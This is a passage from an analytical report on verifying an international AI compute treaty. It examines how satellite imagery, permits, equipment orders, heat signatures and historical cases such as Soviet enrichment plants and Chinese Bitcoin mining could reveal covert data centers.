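Epoch AI says actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Its estimates have been closer than that, nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true capacity and between 77% and 118% of a reference figure elsewhere. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those reference figures, and its largest error was higher before that. Its further analysis is probably a fairer guide, and suggests that 80% of estimates of computer power fall within a factor of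 1.4 of the truth.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated its power at 1,500 MW. Epoch's analysts noticed the mistake only because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. They know American designs well, and might not notice a similar mistake at a Chinese data center with an unfamiliar design.

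Several independent clues make an estimate more reliable. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six, including the substations, the gas turbines and the cooling equipment. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A covert site would offer fewer clues, because some of the clues for Abilene came from public reports of the site's power.

How much the error matters depends on the treaty. If the treaty bans undeclared clusters, a site estimated to draw between 50 and 200 MW is illegal at any power in that range. The error matters more if the treaty limits training to 10^27 operations, because a 400 MW site that just reaches the limit in 100 days could appear to draw anywhere from 200 to 800 MW.

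Cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use. Analysts sometimes look for moving fans to tell whether the equipment is running. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade leaves colored fringes in the image. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses these fringes to conclude that one building at a Virginia data center is operating. This method works only with very sharp images.

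Some buildings have no obvious outdoor fans to count. Amazon's standard data center is one, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. That would make future sites easier to monitor, but a covert run using chips that went missing years ago could still fit in the older kind of building.

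### Finding a site nobody has pointed out

Epoch AI usually knows roughly where to look before it opens an image, and searching without such a lead is much harder. News reports placed Amazon's Mississippi data centers in Madison County, and Epoch's analysts found them by scanning the county for cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

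Researchers have tried for at least a decade to automate the search for data centers in satellite images. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained a program to classify Landsat images, whose pixels are too coarse to show individual fans. Treaty researchers now rely on a result from Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who published a data center classifier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

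Four misses can't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier starts to work. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites there were. If the classifier found ten out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level; with 100 out of 100, that upper limit would fall to 3%. The number of other buildings it mistook for data centers is also missing and is at least as important, since even a low false-alarm rate across a whole country would produce more false alarms than inspectors could check.

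Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection floor of about 10 MW rests on this single open study. They note that intelligence agencies may do better and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in Clymer's sample. Against active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites no higher than power monitoring. They expect satellites to work only partly at about 100 MW and to fail at 10 MW and below.

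They also give a physical reason for a floor near 10 MW, based on the cooling equipment that sites of each size normally use.

| Facility power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers of all kinds on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
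| 0.1 MW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings |

The argument is plausible, since cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole data center fits into a 12-meter container. But the argument relies on a 10 MW site fitting into 2,000 square meters, a figure that also comes from Clymer, so it is not fully independent support for his result. It also assumes that the operator uses the smallest possible building. If the same 10 MW were in a building above 18,500 square meters, the chance of it having cooling towers would be almost 50%.

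The Federation of American Scientists is more skeptical about searching. In its study, a trained imagery analyst who has worked with Epoch AI writes that finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. The analyst describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. This does not necessarily contradict Clymer's result, since recognizing a data center in an image that contains one is easier than finding that image among millions without one.

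Epoch AI's database gives some idea of what a small team can find with public information. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30 to 78%). That is a big advance on the 15% of chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, although the two measures differ slightly. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW are probably missing. Most of the sites it has found are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits.

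Price isn't much of an obstacle for a government. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Covering all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price, and industrial areas are only a small part of the country. Identifying data centers requires the sharpest images, which cost more. According to the study, analysts need pixels of 50 cm or less to identify a data center's main features, and smaller than 30 cm to make out the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

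### Watching a site being built

Construction is easier to see than operation because it changes a large area of ground over many months. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that the company Khazna announced on 15 October 2024. An image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards there. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement, with 10-meter pixels, shows the outline of the site.

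In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was still incomplete in August. Khazna had also promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, but later changed the date for the first phase to December 2026. A foreign government would have gotten a more accurate schedule from the images than from the company's statements.

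Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas a state with a covert site would understate it. Images would show the true progress equally well, but the researchers studying Ajman already knew the site was a data center. In May 2024 nothing in the construction yards indicated this. Builders install the identifying features, such as cooling equipment and substations, after the walls and roof. The layout of the foundations, which is visible only during construction, may show how many rows of computers the operator plans to install.

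The study's other case was xAI's first data center in Memphis. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image giving the capacity of a planned substation as 150 MW. A later image showed another substation of about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's statements confirmed this. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The substation method was more accurate because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation. A monitor in a closed country would have to get that figure from another site.

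xAI had moved into an existing factory, so there was much less construction to see than in Ajman. Satellites could still have recorded the cooling equipment and substations arriving outside. For a covert site in an old building, that may be the only stage of the work visible from above.

### Underground and underwater sites

Moving the computers underground hides the building but not the heat, because rock absorbs heat too slowly. Over 100 days, warmth penetrates only a few meters into granite, so a tunnel wall that warms by 20 °C can absorb about 16 watts per square meter. Absorbing 10 MW would take more than 600,000 square meters of wall, or about 30 km of tunnel five meters wide and five meters high.

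An underground site has to bring its heat to the surface through air shafts, cooling towers or water pipes. Satellite images can show fans and towers above a tunnel as clearly as those beside a building. But this equipment can also belong to a legitimate site, since deep mines need powerful ventilation and the hottest ones have large refrigeration plants.

The digging may be visible too. Excavating a hall with a floor area of 2,000 square meters and a height of 10 meters produces about 54,000 tonnes of rock, or 1,800 truckloads of 30 tonnes. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence services already have ways to detect underground construction, which a treaty body could apply to data centers. At a working mine, though, 1,800 truckloads would attract no attention, and an old mine might need little new digging. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a much more practical way to evade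 a treaty than underwater ones, because technicians can still reach the computers.

A site that uses water for cooling may leave a warm patch where the water comes out. Analysts have long used this to monitor nuclear sites. At North Korea's Yongbyon complex, they look for warm water entering the river and for melted ice and snow to judge whether the reactors are running. The older reactor there produces only 20 to 25 MW of heat, which is between the outputs of the two smaller reference sites. However, a treaty monitor would not know exactly where the outlet is, as the analysts do at Yongbyon.

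A large river dilutes the heat quickly. If the river carries 100 cubic meters a second, the 10 MW site would warm it by 0.02 °C, the 100 MW site by 0.2 °C and the 1,000 MW site by 2.4 °C. Only the last would be easy to see once the water had mixed. A pond retains heat much longer. The 10 MW site would keep a 10-hectare pond about 3 °C warmer than its neighbors. Even free Landsat images could show the difference, since the pond would fill about ten pixels.

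The sea can hide much more heat. Teague and colleagues mention that satellites tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 km from the outlet, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface in one place. They calculate that a 150 to 200 MW underwater data center, spread over several hectares at a depth of 35 meters, would warm the surface by less than 0.3 °C in a current faster than 0.17 meters per second. Most coastal currents are faster than that, and the surface temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3 °C. In a calm lake or sheltered bay, the same heat could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

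Teague and colleagues therefore recommend watching the ships. They estimate that only 20 to 30 vessels worldwide can lay the power cables such a site would need, and that technicians would have to return repeatedly for repairs during a training run.

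## Permits, tenders and equipment orders

Satellite analysts usually need a hint about where to look, and it often comes from documents. A large power supply normally requires approvals from several authorities and contracts with many companies, and much of this paperwork exists before there is anything to photograph.

### The usual paper trail

The table lists the main documents for a site of 100 MW or more, roughly in the order they appear. The lead times are estimates.

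| Document | Who files it | Who can read it | What it discloses | Time before power flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building approval | the developer, often through a shell company | usually anyone in the United States; partly public in China | location, floor area, number of buildings | 1 to 3 years |
| Grid connection filing | the developer with the utility, then the utility with its regulator | an edited version is often public in the United States; mainly grid companies and planners in China | megawatts, voltage, start date | 1 to 6 years |
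| Air and water permits | the developer | usually anyone in the United States; partly public in China | number and size of generators, water use | a few months to 2 years |
| Procurement tender | public bodies and state-owned companies | anyone, unless the project is secret | address, floor area, equipment, budget | 1 to 2 years |
| Equipment order | the developer or a contractor | the manufacturer and its suppliers | rated power, number of units, delivery date | several months to 4 years |

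North Korea publishes none of these.

Air permits are particularly useful in the United States. Epoch AI explains that data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the total often matches the site's peak demand. A 100 MW site with full backup would need about 34 generators of 3 MW. The largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup, so estimates based on their permits can be too low. Permit applications for gas turbines often also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

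### Hidden buyers and visible loads

American technology companies often conceal their involvement in data center projects. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposed data centers in 14 states and found that, in most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies (Kainz, 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*). A separate study found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

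In Mason County, Kentucky, 18 landowners agreed to sell to a company whose name they didn't know. Officials refused requests from a resident and NBC News for the project's records, because Kentucky law exempts records about where a business might locate. But the area's power cooperative had disclosed in July 2025 that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. So the size of the load was public up to six years before the site would use that much power, while the buyer was still secret.

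Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, followed a similar course. Power Magazine's *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation* reports that Laidley LLC approached parish officials in July 2024 about "Project Sucre". That summer Laidley also applied for a water quality certification for a data center campus on more than 2,250 acres of farmland. On 30 October the utility, Entergy Louisiana, asked state regulators to approve three gas power plants of 754 MW each and a 500-kilovolt line for one customer, whose name it had blacked out. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* reported the location and the planned plants before anyone had officially named the company. Meta confirmed its involvement on 4 December.

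The site's exact demand stayed secret for longer. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* names Laidley as a Meta subsidiary, but the public version of the *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel* in the same case omits the expected load. The planned power plants still gave a good indication of it. Two plants totaling 1,508 MW would stand beside the data center, and a third would bring the total to 2,262 MW. An analyst could reasonably have guessed a load between those figures, a narrower range than counting fans usually gives.

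The investment mentioned in Entergy's filing, at least $5 billion, would have been a worse guide to the project's power demand. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per 1,000 MW, $5 billion would pay for only about 170 MW. Even if that sum left out the computers, it would cover only about 500 MW. The project has also grown since, and in April 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more plants of the same size for it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks*.

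Documents can also omit a project's purpose. Kainz reports that an environmental group in Minnesota found cities reviewing data centers under a process meant for smaller developments, such as office parks, often without using the words "data center". In Farmington, planning went on for six months before residents learned what the project was. An analyst searching public records for "data center" would have missed it.

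These companies were hiding from competitors and neighbors but still had to tell the utility how much power they wanted. A government planning a covert run would have to tell its utility too, but it could keep the utility's filing from the public.

### Military sites and temporary equipment

Even in the United States, a security agency can avoid much of the normal process. A federal agency building on federal land doesn't need the county's zoning approval. Federal sites generally need air permits, but the president can exempt a site for a year at a time if he decides the country's paramount interest requires it. Agencies can also classify contracts and environmental reviews.

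An exemption can draw attention to the site it protects. In 1995, after workers sued over toxic waste at the secret air base known as Area 51, President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing environmental information. His published order referred to the Air Force's "operating location near Groom Lake, Nevada", which the government had previously avoided naming.

Local suppliers keep records too. The National Security Agency (NSA) buys water for its data center in Bluffdale, Utah, from the city. When The Salt Lake Tribune requested the water records, the city refused. According to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered To Disclose How Much Water It Uses*, the city's attorney, speaking for military lawyers, argued that the figures could reveal the site's electricity use and therefore its computing power. A state committee voted 5–0 to release the records.

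The records showed that water use had peaked at 6.2 million gallons a month, or 200,000 a day, AP reported in 2014. Army engineers had predicted a million a day. The NSA wouldn't say whether the center was running, but an author who had written about it concluded from the records that it probably wasn't fully running.

Later figures allow a rough test of the attorney's argument. The Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* (2022) reports that the center uses 65 MW and drew more than 128 million gallons of water in a year. If all that water had evaporated, it would have removed about 38 MW of heat. An analyst who knew only the water use would therefore have underestimated the site's power by about 40%, possibly because cold air does part of the cooling in winter. Such an estimate is still accurate enough to distinguish a 10 MW site from a 100 MW one.

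Bluffdale then made such records harder to get. According to KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*, the city stopped sending appeals to the state committee and had the city council decide them instead. The next step after the council was state court.

Temporary equipment can also avoid the permit process. US federal rules treat a portable diesel engine as mobile if it stays in one place for 12 months or less, and Mississippi's regulator applied a similar exemption to xAI's trailer-mounted turbines. A 100-day training run would end well before such an exemption expired.

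### What Chinese authorities publish

China publishes some details of ordinary projects. The Beijing Development and Reform Commission's *2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*, a public list of spot checks on energy reviews, names individual data centers and their owners. Another of its lists, *2025年第三季度内资企业投资项目核准和备案双随机执法检查结果*, names new 220-kilovolt substations and an expansion of one substation's main transformers. Neither list gives megawatts, but a foreign analyst could use both to choose which sites to buy satellite images of.

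Under the State Council's *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例* (2016), China's regulation on company investment projects, approvals go through a national online platform unless a project involves state secrets. The platform's rules, as published by the Liyang government, prohibit officials from handling classified projects on it. The Guizhou Development and Reform Commission's *重大建设项目领域基层政务公开标准指引* likewise applies its disclosure standard only to major projects that aren't classified. A covert training site could therefore be missing from all these records without anyone breaking a disclosure rule.

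Energy reviews have the same gap. Developers must pass an energy review before starting construction. The current rules took effect in September 2025, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025), but the requirement is older. A 2019 list of approvals from the Yueyang Development and Reform Commission exempted projects involving state secrets, as well as projects that burned little fuel and used less than 5 million kWh a year, or about 0.6 MW of continuous demand. The 10 MW reference site uses nearly 18 times that much electricity, but a 0.4 MW site, just large enough to reach the lowest proposed training limit in 100 days, would have been below the threshold.

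The Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) covers renovations and technical upgrades as well as new buildings, so putting computers into an old factory would normally require an energy-saving and carbon review. Before the review, builders may demolish old buildings, level the land and connect water and electricity. An analyst who finds no review should therefore regard permanent foundations as abnormal, but not a cleared site with a power line.

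#### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify about three dozen planned AI data centers in western China. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 such centers in the last quarter of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The companies said openly in their investment plans that they meant to acquire Nvidia H100s and H200s, which the United States didn't allow Nvidia to sell to China at the time.

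According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, about 70% of the computing capacity would go into one complex near the city of Yiwu. Its roughly 80,000 chips would draw about 113 MW with the inputs used here. Reporters used approvals and tenders to find this planned site, which would draw slightly more power than the 100 MW reference site.

The documents didn't show how the companies would get the chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted the companies could get so many, and that by June 2025 at least seven projects were under construction or had won tenders for computing services. Other outlets repeated these findings from Bloomberg's analysis, so the evidence comes from one investigation. It is good evidence that the companies planned the sites, but weak evidence that the chips exist.

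#### Tenders for facilities Beijing denied

The companies in Xinjiang were breaking American rules and had little reason to hide their plans from Chinese officials. The region's detention camps are a harder test because the Chinese government denied they existed, yet local authorities had published tenders to build them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* used 73 procurement and construction bids worth about 680 million yuan. AFP examined more than 1,500 government documents, according to Dawn's *Inside China's Xinjiang internment camps*.

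ChinaFile's *What Satellite Images Can Show Us about ‘Re-education’ Camps in Xinjiang* describes how Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, found camps by taking addresses from tender notices and looking them up on Google Earth. He could also compare the floor areas in the notices with the buildings he saw. Most of his notices dated from 2016 and 2017. Officials then stopped publishing new notices and deleted many old ones, which he took as a sign that they had realized people were tracking them. After that he relied increasingly on witnesses.

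In one county, documents mentioned one new camp and five converted buildings, and Zhang found only the new camp. A covert training site in an old factory could be as hard to locate as those converted buildings, even for an analyst who had seen a tender for it. The site would also produce fewer documents than the camps did, because many counties had to hire builders for the camps, and the government could classify the site from the start.

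### Orders for transformers and generators

Even if a government classifies its own permits, it can't classify a foreign manufacturer's order book. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal hidden data centers, which need many specialized components besides chips.

Large transformers are the most promising equipment to track. Manufacturers build them to order and need to know the voltage, rated power and delivery date. Only a few dozen companies make the largest ones, and customers often wait two years or more. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs a special trailer or rail car, so haulage companies and road authorities also learn where it is going. Large gas turbines have even fewer makers and longer waits.

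The next table gives estimates of what each reference site would order. They assume that each site can keep running if one main transformer fails, and that it has full diesel backup and air-cooled chillers. Transformer capacity is in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts for this kind of load.

| Facility power | Main transformers | 3 MW generators | 1 MW chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
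| 10 MW | 2 of 12.5 MVA | 4 | 10 |
| 100 MW | 3 of 63 MVA | 34 | 100 |
| 1,000 MW | 6 of 240 MVA | 334 | 1,000 |

The smallest site's orders would look like those of a hospital or a small factory. An order for 334 generators would stand out at any manufacturer, but a buyer could split it among several. An order for switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate faulty equipment, would reveal the voltage and the number of circuits but little about the building's purpose.

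This approach depends on the state buying abroad. The United States imports most of its large transformers, so foreign companies would probably know about a covert American site's order. China makes nearly all of its own and also exports many. It adds very roughly 250,000 MVA of transformers a year at 220 kilovolts and above. The 1,000 MW site's six transformers would be about 0.6% of that, and the 100 MW site's belong to a smaller class that Chinese factories make in larger numbers. Chinese manufacturers have bought some parts abroad, such as German switches that adjust a transformer's voltage while it runs, but the supplier needn't know where the transformer will end up.

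Iran also makes its own transformers and gas turbines, largely because of sanctions. Order books are therefore most useful for monitoring a state that has money but no heavy electrical industry, such as one of the smaller Gulf states. They would reveal little about China, the country that treaty researchers worry about most apart from the United States.

### When a site has no paperwork

For North Korea, the closest substitute for public documents is other countries' trade data. UN sanctions have banned exports of industrial machinery and electrical equipment to the country since December 2017, so a large transformer would have to be smuggled in and wouldn't be openly declared to customs. The strain on the grid might be more visible. South Korean estimates put North Korea's electricity generation at about 25 TWh a year, an average of about 2,900 MW. A 100 MW site would use more than 3% of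 that, and a 1,000 MW site about a third.

In a closed state, a lack of documents is only weak evidence that no covert site exists. If a covert 100 MW site had a 90% chance of leaving no document that outsiders could find, a search that found nothing would lower the odds that such a site exists by only a tenth.

Missing documents matter more once a satellite has found a large site, because the analyst can ask how often innocent sites of that size also lack paperwork. Suppose 90% of covert sites lack it. If 10% of innocent sites do too, as might be true in the United States, the missing documents multiply the odds that the site is covert by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If 25% do, which is a guess for China, the odds are multiplied by 3.6. In North Korea, no site has public paperwork, so its absence doesn't help distinguish covert sites from innocent ones.

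Secret military sites would cause many of the false alarms in China, because the same exemptions apply to them. Evidence of power use can help rule these sites out, since few military bases draw 100 MW day and night. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. If a site has similar lines but no industrial plant that needs them and no approval on record, a treaty body would have good grounds to request an inspection.

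## What earlier hidden electrical loads show

Governments and criminals have hidden large electrical loads before, and outsiders have sometimes learned how well the concealment worked. Soviet uranium enrichment is the closest match to a state's covert training run, because one plant drew about as much power as the 1,000 MW reference site and had the government's full protection. Illegal cryptocurrency mines rarely have that protection, but like an AI training site, they are buildings full of computers that run day and night.

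### A photograph of a control room

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union increased that share by gaseous diffusion, which means pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The compressors that pumped the gas used a huge amount of electricity, and a plant's output was proportional to its power use, so the CIA could estimate how much bomb material a Soviet plant made if it knew how much power the plant drew.

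The Soviet government built its atomic plants in closed cities deep inside the country. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, these cities stood in dense forest and appeared on no maps. *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst, persuaded an Air Force officer to propose photographing the Urals from a B-25 bomber. The plane would take off from Iran and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission in December 1949.

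Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) describes how the CIA eventually got its estimate. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a colleague who had once controlled Boston's power supply, showed Lowenhaupt a picture from *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. It was of the control room of the Urals power grid in Sverdlovsk, where a diagram of the network covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters and cropped the edges, and Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant.

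He began with a panel so long that it had to represent a power station with many generators. The Kama hydroelectric station had 24 small ones, and the lines on the wall matched a diagram of its transmission lines that a Soviet trade journal had published.

From there Reeves could follow the lines to other panels. The Soviet press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the panel at the other end of those lines. Another line led from that substation to the South Urals power station, whose panel had eight dots. A British delegation had found eight generators there in 1957, and five at another station whose panel had five dots. Reeves concluded that these dots represented generators and that the diagram covered most of the Urals, with north on the left.

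Three large substations on the diagram were not needed to supply any city. Their locations fitted three atomic sites the CIA already knew of or suspected: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, an enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose was unknown.

The top and left of the diagram were missing, so Reeves reconstructed the lines there from other sources. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first 220-kilovolt line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. American reconnaissance balloons had photographed the strips of cleared forest under some of the lines. One set of photographs showed that the line from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed the industrial town of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station at Nizhnyaya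 Tura existed to supply the atomic sites. Reeves also found a copy of the *Ogonyok* picture that showed slightly more of the top, which suggested another substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

By April 1959 he had concluded that seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the enrichment plant. From these lines and the power stations connected to them, he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. Lowenhaupt doesn't reproduce the calculation. As a rough check, if a heavily loaded line of that period carried perhaps 50 MW at 110 kilovolts and 200 MW at 220 kilovolts, the ten lines together would have carried 950 MW.

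In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant. Analysts who studied the pictures concluded that Reeves's figure was about 10% too high, so the plant probably drew around 900 MW. This revised figure was also a CIA estimate, because the agency never saw the plant's meter. Even so, the error was smaller than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows when it estimates computer power from cooling equipment.

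Reeves was measuring a plant the CIA already knew about. His work was less useful for identifying the unexplained complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. He estimated that the complex drew up to 100 MW, but only the U-2 photographs showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

The work was also slow. Reeves needed eight months and more than a hundred Soviet articles, along with reports from visiting delegations and returned prisoners of war. Construction at Verkh Neyvinsk had begun more than a decade before that work started. A late estimate was still useful because the plant was going to run for many years, whereas the 1,000 MW reference site would pass the highest proposed training limit in 42 days. Modern satellite images of transmission lines would save a lot of those eight months.

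The plant was also a much larger part of its grid than a covert site would be in China. The CIA (1961) estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of available capacity, excluding power brought in on a long-distance line from the Volga. The plant's 900 MW was about 14% of that. A 1,000 MW site would account for less than 0.1% of China's average demand, although its share of a provincial grid would be larger.

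### Why centrifuges ended the method

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion uses. It spins the gas very fast, which pushes the heavier atoms outward. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, from the French educational website La Radioactivité, gives 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 50 kWh for centrifuges. Italy's energy research agency, ENEA (2007), gives 2,400 to 2,500 kWh and 50 to 60 kWh.

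France has used both diffusion and centrifuges to enrich uranium at Tricastin. At full capacity, its diffusion plant needed the output of three or four nuclear reactors next door. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* says the centrifuge plant that replaced it reached a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016. The table shows the average power each method needs for that much enrichment, and for the amount that a 900 MW diffusion plant, the size of the one at Verkh Neyvinsk, could do at modern efficiency.

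| Enrichment per year | Power with diffusion | Power with centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 million SWU (Tricastin) | about 2,100 MW | 43 to 51 MW |
| about 3.2 million SWU | 900 MW | 18 to 23 MW |

Reeves's margin of error at Verkh Neyvinsk was 150 MW, at least six times what a centrifuge plant with the same output would have drawn. He could not have found such a plant by looking for large substations that no city needed. The Soviet Union began using centrifuges on an industrial scale in the early 1960s, only a few years after his estimate. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would have underestimated production as centrifuges took over.

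La Radioactivité notes that gaseous diffusion needed so much power that only the major industrial nations could enrich uranium. Centrifuges need much less, so monitors had to rely more on other evidence. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed another at Fordow in 2009.

Computing has had no single jump in efficiency as large as this, but steady improvement could have the same effect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, it will improve 50-fold in a little over eight years, and a 100-day run of 10^27 operations, which takes 400 MW with H100s, would then take about 8 MW. H100s that went missing before a treaty will not become more efficient, so power monitoring will remain useful for longer if the treaty body can keep newer chips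 out of covert programs.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

Bitcoin mining computers guess at solutions to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds one earns new bitcoins. Their combined guessing speed, called the hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is 10^18 guesses. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly solutions appear, but the estimate doesn't show where the computers are.

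China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The figures by country in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) come from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and record where they connect from. The pools recorded practically no mining in China in July and August 2021, but 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total. China's recorded share was still 21.11% in January 2022.

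Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many of them had never stopped. They had probably connected through foreign proxy servers to hide their location, then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. The same records put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. If they are right, the zero recorded for July and August is a poor measure of how much electricity miners used, because it depended on how well they hid their internet connections.

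The latest figures come from Luxor, a mining services company that runs the website Hashrate Index. Luxor combines pool data with data on trade in mining machines and use of their control software (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, or about 145 EH/s. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2%, or 115 EH/s, in the third quarter of 2026, and attributed the past year's decline to enforcement in Xinjiang.

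Two Cambridge figures can be used to convert hashrate into power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed companies that together had 268 EH/s of hashrate and 7,300 MW of power in June 2024, or 27 MW per EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate that the whole network was using 190 TWh a year in December 2025. That is an average of 21,700 MW, or about 20 MW per EH/s at the hashrate of the time. The next table applies both rates to Luxor's hashrate estimates for mid-2026, which include legal mining in countries that allow it.

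| Country | Hashrate | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| China | 115 EH/s | 2,300 to 3,100 MW |
| Kazakhstan | 15 EH/s | 300 to 410 MW |
| Malaysia | 6 EH/s | 120 to 160 MW |
| Venezuela | 6 EH/s | 120 to 160 MW |
| Iran | 2 EH/s | 40 to 55 MW |

Illegal miners with older machines would use more power than this. Even at the low end, mines in China draw more than twice as much power as the largest reference site, five years after the government banned mining.

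The miners' locations are much less certain than their total power use. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) says that public data have no regional breakdown within China, and it names Xinjiang based on accounts from machine suppliers. The total could come from a few hundred sites of 10 MW each or from more than 20,000 sites of 100 kW each, which would be very different problems for anyone trying to detect them.

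Bitcoin mining may persist in China because the authorities aren't trying very hard to find it, rather than because they can't. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reports that individuals and companies are taking advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data center construction in energy-rich provinces. Local officials with surplus electricity to sell have a reason to overlook miners who buy it.

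A treaty monitor would also know less about a covert training run than Luxor knows about Chinese mining. Miners have to send their solutions to the outside world to get paid. The results of a training run can stay inside the building until the run finishes, and there is no public record of how much training is going on worldwide.

### How Malaysia finds its illegal mines

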